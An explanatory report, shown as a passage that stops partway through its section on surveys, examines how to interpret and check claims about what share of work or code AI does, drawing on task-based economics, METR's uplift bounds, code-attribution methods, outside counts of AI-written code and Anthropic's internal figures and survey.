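# How reliable are people's claims about how much of their work AI does?

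## What a claimed share of work can mean

Engineers, executives and survey respondents often put a number on how much of their work artificial intelligence (AI) does. An engineer might say that AI writes 90% of her code, or a manager that it handles half of a department's work. A share claim is a statement that AI does a given percentage of the work of a person, team or company. Such claims are easily mistaken for claims about productivity, as when someone hears that AI does 90% of a person's work and concludes that the person gets ten times as much done. Evidence about share claims comes from surveys, counts of code, payroll records, randomized trials and usage logs. These sources often seem to conflict, partly because their numbers describe different quantities.

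Employers need to know what a claimed share means when they make decisions about staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, describes two possible outcomes when AI lets workers produce more. Employment and wages can rise if demand for the output also grows, but a firm that only wants the same output as before may cut jobs or pay. An employer who takes a claim that AI does 60% of the work to mean that 60% of the staff are unnecessary could make an expensive mistake.

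People who forecast AI progress are interested in AI that speeds up AI research because it would bring later systems sooner. In April 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a survey figure suggesting that its newest model made staff about four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a true fourfold gain would move the median forecast for an automated coder from four years away to about 1.3 years away. Greenblatt did not believe the gain was that large, and guessed that AI helped about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast.

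Economists use shares of work to estimate AI's effect on the economy. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) approximates the gain in national output by multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. If the fraction used is twice the true one, the estimated gain will also be twice as large as it should be.

### A job as a bundle of tasks

All such estimates rest on the idea that a job is a bundle of tasks. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sets out the task-based framework, in which a firm compares the cost of having a worker do each task with the cost of having a machine or a program do it, and picks the cheaper. As AI improves, firms shift more tasks to it. A natural way to interpret "AI does 30% of this job" is then to list the job's tasks and see which ones have shifted to AI.

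The list of tasks still needs weights. The usual list comes from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used survey answers on how often workers do each of 12,495 O\*NET tasks to compute each task's share of its occupation. These are shares of working time only if all the tasks in an occupation take equally long, which is a strong assumption for a job that includes both answering messages and designing a database. A share of tasks also doesn't convert into a share of jobs. Garicano, Li and Wu point out in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labor markets price jobs, not tasks, so the effect on an occupation depends partly on how costly it is to separate its tasks.

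It also matters whether a person checks the work AI does. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of steps. In a manual step, a person does the work alone. In an augmented step, AI does the work and a person checks it. In an automated step, AI's output goes on to the next step with no human check. In the paper's example, a data scientist asks AI for a draft report. AI fetches the data, runs the analysis and writes the report, but the data scientist checks only the report, so the first two steps are automated and the third is augmented.

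### One working week, four true answers

The AI-authored share is the part of an output that AI produced, such as the share of lines in merged code (code that a team has accepted into its common codebase) that AI wrote. The AI-assisted share is the part of a person's work in which she uses AI at all, and the fully delegated share is the part that she hands to AI with little or no checking. A time saving is the hours that AI makes unnecessary, as a percentage of hours worked. A speed-up is the time a task takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. Value uplift is the factor by which AI raises the worth of a person's total work.

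A hypothetical engineer worked 40 hours a week before she used AI, 16 of them coding. AI now writes 90% of the lines she merges. She uses it in tasks that took 24 of those 40 hours: all of the coding, plus 8 hours of documents and email, where it helps with the wording but saves no time. She hands over routine coding tasks that used to take 4 hours and never checks the results. The other 12 hours of coding now take 10, including the time she spends explaining what she wants and reading and repairing the output, so her total coding time has fallen from 16 hours to 10.

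| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI-authored share | lines by AI ÷ all merged lines | 90% |
| AI-assisted share | 24 ÷ 40 hours | 60% |
| Fully delegated share | 4 ÷ 40 hours | 10% |
| Time saving | (16 − 10) ÷ 40 hours | 15% |
| Speed-up on coding | 16 ÷ 10 | 1.6 |
| Speed-up on the whole week | 40 ÷ 34 | 1.18 |

She could say that AI does 90%, 60%, 10% or 15% of her work without exaggerating. Even within one row of the table, the figure depends on what is counted. Anthropic's leaders have said that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a figure of more than 80%. The second figure is lower because it covers only merged lines, while the first includes scripts and experiments. The share of hours also depends on which week is measured. The table uses her week before AI. A log of her current week, before she fills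 the free time, would show 18 of 34 hours with AI, or 53%, and would leave out the delegated tasks because she no longer spends any time on them.

The table has no row for value uplift, which depends on what she does with the six hours. Her output rises by about 18% if she spends them on more of the same mix of work, and not at all if she goes home early. Something close to the second case seems to be common. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) documents a near-zero correlation between the time workers save with generative AI and their gains in output, with the saved time going mostly to leisure on the job and to other tasks. Workers may be glad of that, but an employer who expected 15% more output will not get it.

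Uncaught mistakes can cancel out the time AI saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a worker who finishes 28 minutes sooner with AI but lets two wrong figures through. If each one later takes someone more than 14 minutes to deal with, the tool has lost time overall. The paper calls this threshold the breakeven defect cost. Someone whose trust in the AI is m times too high also checks less and finishes sooner, but the errors they miss take up more time than they saved. The paper derives a net loss of κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes, where κ is the average time needed to find an existing error. If κ is ten minutes and m is three, the loss is about nine minutes. A high fully delegated share can therefore mean either that the AI is very reliable or that the person has stopped checking its work.

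### Why a large share can bring a small gain

Suppose that a part p of working time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays as it was. What took one hour now takes (1 − p) + p/s hours, so the overall speed-up is

1/(1 − p + p/s).

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computer processors in 1967. For the engineer, p is 16/40, or 0.4. If AI made her coding eight times as fast instead of 1.6 times, the 16 hours would shrink to 2, and her overall speed-up would be 1/(0.6 + 0.05), or 1.54. Even if coding took no time, she would still have 24 hours of other work, so the speed-up could not exceed 1.67. Anthropic says it ran into this limit itself when human review became a new bottleneck because the company was producing so much more code.

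Checking also explains why two jobs with the same share can gain very different amounts. Suppose AI can do three of the five steps in each of two workflows. If the three steps are next to each other, a worker can let AI do them all and check the result once. If they alternate with human steps, she has to check three times. When each check takes 20 minutes, she spends 20 minutes checking in the first workflow and an hour in the second. Leaving the check until the end has its own risk, since three steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. In data on business processes and occupations, Demirer and colleagues found that AI carried out less of the work where AI-suited steps were scattered, with the share of those steps held equal.

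A different reason applies to code. In another post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that engineers whose code is 90% AI-written are probably less than twice as productive, because AI lets people generate a lot of code of very low value. A reader objected that engineers are responsible for what they commit to a shared codebase, so the guess implies that the quality of committed code has dropped a lot. That objection is fair if the extra code is supposed to be bad, but it has less force if the code is fine and just not very important.

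Even colleagues disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, used that figure to estimate the rise in total output. If researchers used to spend half of their time coding, and if code and other work combine in the standard way that economists call Cobb-Douglas, total output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83. This calculation treats a line of AI code as equal to a line of human code. If AI instead needs 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, and helps less with high-stakes code, the factor falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa settles on about 2.5 and says that others at METR disagree. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity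 gain".

### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Amdahl's formula can also understate the gain, because it holds the mix of tasks fixed, whereas people who get faster at one kind of work usually do more of it. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, treats the formula as a lower bound that is correct when tasks are perfect complements, meaning each is useless without the others. For a fivefold speed-up on tasks that used to fill 10% of someone's time, the lower bound is a gain of 8.7%. If the person keeps spending 10% of their time on those tasks, the gain is 17.5%, and it reaches 40% if the sped-up work is a good substitute for the rest. With perfect substitutes it would be 400%, because the person would drop everything else.

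The overall speed-up also depends on whether the share is of the week before AI or the week now. If an engineer is eight times faster on what was 40% of her week before AI, her overall speed-up is 1.54, as above. If the 40% is of her current 40-hour week, she spends 16 hours on work that would have taken 128 hours without AI, and 24 hours on other work. The whole week's work would have taken 152 hours without AI, so her overall speed-up is 3.8. Someone who hears only "eight times faster on 40% of my work" cannot tell which calculation to do.

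In May 2026 METR gave names to these quantities. Old tasks are the mix that a person did before AI was available, and new tasks are the mix she chooses once it is, including those for which she does not use it. Under certain assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks.

In METR's example, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). Each takes an hour, and she does four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't change the time for a document. She still divides her day evenly, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests. Her old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. Her new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve without it, an uplift of 50%. The value uplift depends on how the work is valued. METR uses the square root of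 documents times pull requests, which gives more value to a balanced mix, so value rises from √16 to √32, an uplift of 41%.

The three figures are close together because the change is modest. They differ more in METR's harder case, where a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. An engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests used to finish four documents and 0.8 of a pull request, and now finishes four of each. Her old tasks would now take 4.8 hours instead of 8, a productivity gain of 67%. Her new tasks would have taken 24 hours by hand, a gain of 200%. The value of her work rises by 124%. She could honestly report that AI makes her 1.7 times or three times as productive on the same day.

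Statisticians know this problem from the cost of living. When prices change, they can compare the cost of the goods that people used to buy (a Laspeyres index) or of the goods that people buy now (a Paasche index). The true change, i.e., the change in the cost of living equally well, is between the two if tastes are of a suitable kind, a result that goes back to the economist A. A. Konüs in 1924. In the case of AI, hours play the part of money and tasks the part of goods. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, write t⁰ and t¹ for the time each task takes without and with AI, and x⁰ and x¹ for the amounts of each task a person chooses. Summing over tasks,

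uplift on old tasks = Σt⁰x⁰ / Σt¹x⁰,

uplift on new tasks = Σt⁰x¹ / Σt¹x¹.

The lower bound holds because a person with AI can always keep her old mix of tasks, and will change it only if another mix is worth more to her. The upper bound holds because a person without AI would have found a quicker way to produce the same value, so the time the new tasks would have taken by hand overstates the time she would have needed.

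Both arguments assume that people divide their time to get the most value from it and know how much AI helps with each task. To get a single value uplift between the bounds, Cunningham and Whitfill also assume that doing twice as much of every task yields exactly twice the value. Real workplaces don't fully meet these assumptions. METR acknowledges that people act on the speed-up they perceive, that they may use a tool that slows them down today because they expect to get better with it, and that employers find it hard to reward productivity itself. Kwa adds that writing code with AI may simply be more fun.

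Errors of this kind can reverse the order. Suppose AI halves the time for documents and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite. She moves two hours from documents to pull requests and ends the day with four documents and six pull requests. Uplift is 33% on her old tasks and 25% on her new tasks, but by METR's measure of value she is only 22% better off, which is less than either bound.

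There is also no agreed way to divide work into tasks. METR raised this problem in response to an estimate, based on chat transcripts, of a 17% productivity gain. It argued that the translations people bring to a chatbot may go five times faster, but this doesn't mean that all the translation they used to do would go five times faster too.

### Tasks that people do only because AI made them cheap

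The gap between new tasks and value is widest for tasks that nobody would have done by hand, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". The name comes from Cunningham, who compares AI to a fall in the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota, while other car prices stay the same. A driver who now buys the Cadillac gets a better car, but she gains less than the old price difference, because she was never willing to pay it.

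Cunningham spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT to produce literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours, a speed-up of nearly a hundred. By that measure, he does 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But he doubts that he is twice as productive, since without ChatGPT he would have spent little time on reviews. Similarly, one of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors began to build personal apps when a Claude model could produce a working one at the first attempt, which reduced months of labor to minutes. He had built almost none before, which is evidence that they were not worth much to him relative to the labor they took. Cunningham and Whitfill show that in such cases the calculation from new tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

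A few hours of work with a large speedup can distort an estimate for the whole week. METR's (2026) report on a survey of technical workers gives the example of an academic who spends about 10% of her week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. She can say that AI makes her almost four times as fast (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9), although the other 90% of her week has not changed and the website may hardly matter to her research. For the same reason, when METR (2026) estimated time savings from its own staff's coding transcripts, it treated the result as a soft upper bound on the true uplift.

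Work that people would not have done without AI can still be valuable. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Nobody had set aside four years for this, which suggests that the company valued the fixes at less than four years of work, but they could still have been worth one year, or three. Kwa uses similar reasoning to set a minimum. If people choose to spend an hour on AI-made extras, that hour should be worth at least an hour of their ordinary work. If they choose sensibly, a new task is worth somewhere between the time they spend on it and the time it would have taken by hand, which is a very wide range for the 800 fixes. AI can also make tasks possible that are more valuable than anything a person could do before,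 and METR notes that a measure of speed will not capture this.

### Error, bias and the missing comparison

Even when people agree on what quantity to estimate, they will still make errors. Random error scatters answers on both sides of the truth, while bias pushes them in one direction. If 400 engineers estimate their time savings and each is typically off by 20 percentage points at random, their average will typically be off by about one point. If all 400 overstate by 20 points, their average will also be 20 points too high, and surveying another 4,000 engineers with the same bias won't reduce the error.

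Averaging answers given as multiples, such as "three times", can produce an overestimate even when people are as likely to halve the true figure as to double it. Suppose the true figure is two, and half of the people answer four and the other half answer one. The ordinary average is 2.5, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the n answers together and takes the nth root, is two. METR mentions this as one possible reason for using the geometric mean in surveys.

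The wording of a question can also bias the answers. "How much faster are you with AI?" may refer to the tasks a person would have done anyway or to the tasks they do now. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys were thinking of their current tasks. If so, their answers might be accurate for those tasks but far too high as estimates of value.

Finally, any claim of a gain depends on an estimate of what would have happened without AI. A program can count the lines that AI wrote, and a timer can record the 10 hours that the engineer spent coding. But she can only estimate that the same work would have taken her 16 hours without AI, because she did it only once. Repeating it by hand would not give a fair comparison, because she would already know the solution. Neither would her memory of last year's coding, which was different work done when she had less experience.

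Researchers can get around part of this problem by randomly assigning AI to some tasks or people and comparing the two groups' averages. *Counting the Bandages* explains that such a study identifies the average effect and limits how often the tool could be helping, but can't identify the effect on any single task. The same design can test what people believe about their own counterfactual. In *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2018) asked participants in a business plan competition, whose winners received an average of $50,000, how many employees and what sales they would have had if their result had been reversed. Because the competition was also an experiment, McKenzie could compare their answers with the other group's outcomes. An engineer who says that AI saves her 15% of her week has no such comparison group.

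## Claims about AI-written code and independent counts of it

Counting AI-written code doesn't require estimating what would have happened without AI, so outsiders can sometimes check executives' claims. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113* quotes an early figure that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave on an earnings call. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* collects statements by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (2026) reports several claims from January 2026 and an older one from Microsoft. Google's newest figure comes from *Cloud Next ‘26* (2026), its post about its cloud products, and Anthropic's comes from *When AI builds itself*.

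| Date | Speaker | Wording | What the speaker counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Sundar Pichai, Google | "more than a quarter of all new code" | new code that engineers reviewed and accepted | The Pragmatic Engineer |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | in three to six months, "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" | not stated (forecast) | Redwood Research |
| April 2025 | Satya Nadella, Microsoft | about 30% of code (paraphrase) | not stated | Nolan |
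| September 2025 | Dario Amodei | "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic" | not stated | Redwood Research |
| October 2025 | Dario Amodei | the 90% forecast is "absolutely true" within Anthropic; later, "not uniformly" | not stated | Redwood Research |
| January 2026 | Boris Cherny, head of Claude Code at Anthropic | "For me personally, it has been 100% for two+ months now" | his own code | Nolan |
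| January 2026 | "Roon", a researcher at OpenAI | "100%, I don't write code anymore" | his own code | Nolan |
| April 2026 | Sundar Pichai | "75% of all new code at Google is now AI-generated" | new code that engineers approved | Google |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | "more than 80% of the code we merge" | lines merged to production | Anthropic |

Only Anthropic's figure for May 2026 has a stated unit. Google's "new code" could mean lines, characters or whole changes. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives Google's figures as 25% in 2024, 50% in the fall of 2025 and 75% in April 2026, and says Meta was aiming for a similar level by the middle of the year. Over the same period, Google was moving from tools that complete an engineer's code to agents, which carry out whole tasks. Google's post doesn't explain its method, so outsiders can't tell whether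 the three figures measure the same thing.

Anthropic's staff gave quite different answers within a few months. In NPR's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here*, from October 2025, Cherny declined to give a percentage because the company was "still working on the science". In January he wrote that AI produced "pretty much 100%" of the code across the company, while a spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%. Cherny's claim about his own code is easier to believe, because he knows whether he writes any of it by hand. He also wrote that he had shipped 27 pull requests in one day, which in an eight-hour day is about 18 minutes for each, including the instructions and any checking he did himself. Even if AI wrote exactly 100% of his code, we couldn't tell from that figure how much of his work he had fully delegated.

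### Was the 90% statement true?

Amodei called his forecast "absolutely true" in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. Benioff then asked whether AI was writing 90% of all code at Anthropic. Amodei said this was true on many teams but not all, though journalists mostly reported his first answer.

Redwood Research assessed several readings of the statement. It was true of a minority of teams, where AI wrote about 90% of the merged lines, but false of the whole company, where the average was probably around 50%. If the count includes all code that was of any use, such as scripts run once and thrown away, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%, but that is hard to measure and depends on what one includes. The forecast looks even less accurate if it is applied to all professional programmers. These judgments rest on public remarks and private conversations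 with Anthropic staff, so the 50% is an informed estimate rather than a count.

To judge the forecast, Redwood Research defined "the code" as what people commit to Anthropic's repositories, leaving out synthetic data and code that AI systems generate during their own training. It included code that nobody would have written by hand, as long as it was the sort of thing employees do. On that basis, it expected the forecast to come true after 9 to 15 months instead of 3 to 6. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% of merged lines is from month 14, so even this later estimate may have been slightly early. Redwood Research also defended Amodei against the common claim that he had predicted AI would write all code within a year. He had said only that "we may be in a world" where it did.

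Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the number in an official document, such as a system card (the report a developer releases with a new model), and to say exactly how it measured the share and what it included. It also asked for forecasts about more informative quantities, such as which software tasks AI can do alone and how much it speeds up engineers. *When AI builds itself* met part of the first request seven months later. It gives a date and a unit for its figure and lists two known problems with the count in a footnote, but it doesn't explain how Anthropic decides that Claude wrote a given line.

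### Ways to attribute code to AI

The oldest method counts accepted suggestions. A programmer's editor proposes the rest of a line or block, she presses a key to accept it, and the editor records how much text she accepted. The company can divide this amount by all the text she typed or accepted. The method misses code she pastes in from a chatbot. It also counts suggestions she accepts and then rewrites or deletes, as well as trivial ones such as the end of a long variable name.

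Coding agents leave clearer traces, because an agent often adds a line to a commit (a saved set of changes) that names it as a co-author. Anyone who can see the repository can count these tags. But a tag covers the whole commit, including any parts that a person wrote, and a developer can remove it. Suggestions that a developer accepts in an editor usually leave no tag. OpenAI's Codex is harder to track than some other agents, so Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which tracks tagged pull requests on the code-hosting platform GitHub, estimates the number of Codex pull requests from those that Codex's cloud service opens.

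Developers can also label AI code by hand. *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code* (2025) collected 613 snippets labeled this way from 586 GitHub repositories. Most came from ChatGPT, whose output developers typically copy over themselves, so hand labels cover some code that automatic tags miss. But the sample has barely more than one snippet per repository, even though over half of the repositories had at least 100 commits, so a count based on hand labels will probably be far too low.

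A company can also compare its merged code with logs of what its AI tools wrote. This works well only when everyone uses the same tool, and it requires a rule for counting lines that a person later changed. Anthropic says that its own attribution system misses some of Claude's lines. The lines that it doesn't attribute to Claude also include code generated by ordinary programs, so people didn't write all of them. Suppose that a company merges 1,000 lines, of which 820 come from AI, 100 from ordinary code generators and 80 from people. AI wrote 82% of all the lines but 91% of those written by either AI or a person. Claims of "more than 80%" and "90%" could therefore describe the same code.

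Statistical classifiers guess from the code itself whether AI wrote it, so they don't need tags or logs. Their errors can skew the total. A classifier that catches 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 10% of human ones will flag 26% of all functions when AI wrote 20% of them, and 74% when AI wrote 80%. Researchers who know both error rates can correct for this, but the rates may change whenever a new model writes in a different style.

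### What outsiders have counted

The most careful outside count, Daniotti et al. (2026) in *Science*, used such a classifier to examine over 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers to open-source Python projects on GitHub. About 100,000 of the developers were in the United States, and the rest were sampled from China, France, Germany, India and Russia. The study classified individual functions, which are self-contained blocks of code that each do one job.

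To build the classifier, the researchers needed code whose origin was certain. For human code, they mainly used functions from 2018, before capable AI tools existed. For AI code, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second model write a new function from the description. The two sets did similar things and differed mainly in who wrote them. Given one AI-written and one human-written function, both new to it, the classifier scored the AI-written one higher about 96% of the time. It was somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real conversations with chatbots.

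By the end of 2024, AI wrote an estimated 29% of the Python functions from US developers, compared with 23% to 24% in France and Germany and about 20% in India. An earlier version of the study behind these estimates, *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), found almost no AI-written code in 2020 and sharp rises after the releases of GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. That pattern would be unlikely if the study's classifier had mostly flagged human-written code by mistake.

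The researchers also estimated how much developers gained by comparing each developer's output when they used more AI and when they used less, allowing for trends that affected everyone. An increase from no AI-written functions to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. Experienced developers accounted for the whole effect, with a gain of 6.2%. Those early in their careers showed no significant gain in commits, even though newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced users.

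The estimated gain is much less certain than the estimated share. Between the two versions of the study, the share hardly changed (from 30.1% to 29%), while the gain rose from 2.4% to 3.6%. Daniotti et al. explain that errors in measuring each person's AI use probably make the estimated gain too small. But developers may use AI more in quarters when they have more to do anyway, which would make the estimate too large. Commits are also an uneven measure of output, since one can contain a corrected typo or a week's work.

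Newer counts mostly track agents. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) looked for agents named as co-authors of pull requests in a million critical open-source repositories. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Claude Code's share of public commits. The broadest figures come from GitHub's annual review, *Octoverse* (2026), as reported by Rojas (2026) in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*.

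| Source | Period | Unit | Population | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniotti et al. | end of 2024 | functions that a classifier attributes to AI | US developers, open-source Python | 29% |
| AI World | May 2026 | pull requests with an agent as co-author | critical open-source repositories | 10% |
| The Next Web | mid-2026 | commits by Claude Code | public GitHub | 4.5% |
| Amplifying | September 2026 | pull requests with an agent's mark | sample of public GitHub | 32.5% |
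| Rojas | September 2026 | pull requests that began with an agent's draft | GitHub | over 40% |

### Why the numbers differ

Much of the apparent conflict between companies and outsiders arises because their figures come from different dates. Google's 75% is 16 months newer than the 29% in *Science*. Google's figure from October 2024, just over 25%, is close to what the classifier found two months later. Daniotti et al. note that their estimate also resembles the shares Microsoft and Amazon had claimed, and take this as a sign that their results apply beyond open-source code. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because Microsoft's 30% has no stated unit and it is therefore unclear whether it should match a share of Python functions.

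The definition of AI-written code can affect a count more than the date does. AI World's 10% is more recent than the 29% in *Science*, but it leaves out all the code that developers got from chatbots or from suggestions in their editors. A share of pull requests also doesn't convert into a share of code, because pull requests vary in size. If agents open four pull requests of 300 lines each and people open six of 100 lines each, agents account for 40% of the pull requests and 67% of the lines. GitHub's data suggest that agents' pull requests do differ in size from others, since 87% of those started by agents changed more than one file, against 79% of the rest. GitHub also counts a pull request as agent-started even if a person then rewrites the draft.

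AI's share of code also depends on whose code is counted. Anthropic's engineers can use new Claude models before the public can, and they have reasons to use them as much as possible. Redwood Research mentions that these may include learning what the tools can do and testing the company's own product. The maintainers of critical open-source packages may be much more cautious about what they accept. Even for the same month, September 2026, Amplifying attributes 32.5% of pull requests to agents, while GitHub attributes over 40%. Amplifying sampled only public pull requests and counted those with visible marks of an agent, whereas GitHub could use its internal data. GitHub describes its own figure as a minimum because it can't detect every agent.

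AI's share can rise without people writing less. According to Rojas, agents started 17% of pull requests on GitHub in March 2026, and in September they started 110 million, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that the number of other pull requests also rose, from roughly 90 million to as many as 165 million. Some of those probably came from agents that GitHub failed to detect, but agents still seem to have added a great deal of new activity rather than just taking over existing work.

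### Testing the eightfold increase

Anthropic's post gives two different baselines for its eightfold increase in merged code, 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. Output per engineer was flat until 2024, so the choice among those early years makes little difference, but 2025 already includes part of the rise. Anthropic attributes the increase to the "typical engineer", while Kwa notes that it is an average, calculated by dividing total code by the number of contributors. If nine engineers double their output and a tenth writes 62 times as much as before, the average increase is also eightfold.

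Anthropic's reason for calling the figure an overstatement of the productivity gain is that lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Kwa's basic estimate of the gain, 8^0.5 or 2.83, relies on the Cobb-Douglas relation between code and other work. Kwa tested this assumption by varying the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more code can make up for less of everything else. If β is the share of time that went to coding before AI, g the speed-up per hour of coding, M the increase in code and U the value uplift, then

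U = [βg^(σ−1) + 1 − β]^(1/(σ−1)) and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

The basic estimate is the case where σ is 1. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the model gives:

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Value uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work. If code is of little use without other work, people must have become extremely fast at coding and moved most of their time elsewhere. If code can easily replace other work, they must have moved most of their time into coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much code. The differences in speed-up and in time spent coding nearly cancel, but only because 8 is close to e², or about 7.4. With a threefold or twentyfold increase in code, the uplift would depend much more on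 σ.

The model is more sensitive to the share of their time that people used to spend coding. Kwa assumes 50% because it was roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable, and acknowledges substantial uncertainty. The basic formula gives an uplift of 1.87 if the true share was 30% and 4.29 if it was 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range considerably by publishing how its researchers spent their time before 2025.

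The basic estimate also assumes that all lines are equally valuable, which is doubtful. If AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI code may also be wordier. In a trial of ten developers that METR ran in early 2025, being allowed to use AI increased the number of lines written per task by a factor of 1.22 to 2.57 (95% confidence interval). Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of Anthropic's increase. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was writing most of the code. It then rose to 5.8 times and to eight times, although the newer models did not seem much wordier than earlier ones. But Kwa concedes that code could become bloated once people no longer have time to read it.

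Some of the new code may do things that are hardly worth doing. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page that shows the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one check. Researchers may also spend more time on code than is good for their research. The model assumes that they divide their time in the most productive way, so it would count this extra code as a sign of higher productivity.

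Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, finds it plausible that AI doubles a researcher's output, but thinks Kwa draws too strong a conclusion from a single measure. Rush suggests that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. If so, eight times as many lines would amount to only about 2.5 times as much real code. Kwa's basic formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6, close to the 1.55 that Greenblatt guessed for Anthropic. Kwa's central uplift estimate of 2.5 is still possible, but depends on assumptions about the code that nobody outside Anthropic can check.

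*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendar entries. Both coding assistants and agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output. With agents, this was because code reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Kwa's model assumes that the output of other work stays constant, which is meant to be pessimistic because AI may help with that work too. But if extra code creates extra reviewing, it leaves less time for other work, and the assumption may not be pessimistic enough. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed change before it is merged, which may save reviewers some of that time.

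Even a large uplift for each researcher would speed up AI development by a smaller factor. In April 2026 Anthropic stated that AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. Kwa considers this consistent with a large uplift because progress also depends on computing power. On one estimate of how much researchers and computing power each matter, an uplift of 2.83 for researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 1.77, and doubling it would take an uplift of about 3.5. The same company could therefore truthfully report eight times as much code and less than twice the progress.

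### Commercial interest and access to the data

Most of the people making these claims sell the AI products they praise. Google published its 75% figure in a post for cloud customers, as an example of how it uses its own products. Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, and Amodei also had a forecast to defend. Redwood Research concludes that people shouldn't put much trust in his offhand statements, even about something as simple as a share of code. It has more confidence in specific claims in system cards, because those are subject to more safeguards against false statements.

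The record since then mostly supports this distinction. Anthropic's written figure for May 2026 was lower than what Amodei had said about the company seven months earlier and what Cherny had said in January, even though the tools had improved. A company that only wanted to impress would be unlikely to publish the smaller number and list that number's defects. Anthropic also has a reason to estimate its pace of progress conservatively, because it has set a threshold at a doubling of that pace. Kwa notes that Anthropic hasn't published its method for estimating the pace.

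An accurate count can still mislead if employees have a reason to raise it. Engineers told NPR of pressure to invent work that appears to use AI to please their superiors, and one at Amazon said management encouraged AI even where there was no good reason to use it. Amazon replied that it does not mandate AI use. Such pressure will raise the AI-written share of code whether or not the tools help, and an executive who sees the figure on an internal dashboard may repeat it in good faith. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, which removes one incentive to raise the count but not the wish to be seen using the company's own product.

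But only the companies can see most of the code in question. Public repositories reveal little about what Google or Anthropic merges in private, and the classifier study ends in 2024. Kwa believes Anthropic's internal data could at least partly settle whether a line of code from 2026 is worth as much as one from before 2025.

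## Surveys of technical workers

Counts of code leave out reading, planning, meetings and much of engineers' other work. Surveys can cover all of this, but they rely on people's own estimates. In three surveys from 2025 and 2026, typical answers from engineers and researchers ranged from a 40% gain in the value of work to a fourfold gain in output.

### Anthropic's survey of August 2025

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, when Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were its best models. A notice in several internal chat channels drew 68 responses. Anthropic also messaged 207 people on 20 varied teams, of whom 64 (31%) responded. The first item in the questionnaire, *Claude at Work Survey*, was the respondent's name. Anthropic acknowledges that employees may have exaggerated how much its product helps them because they could not answer anonymously, and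 that people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to respond.

| What Anthropic asked | Result | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| share of work that involves Claude | 59% on average | AI-assisted share |
| how much more they get done in the same time | 50% more on average | gain in output |
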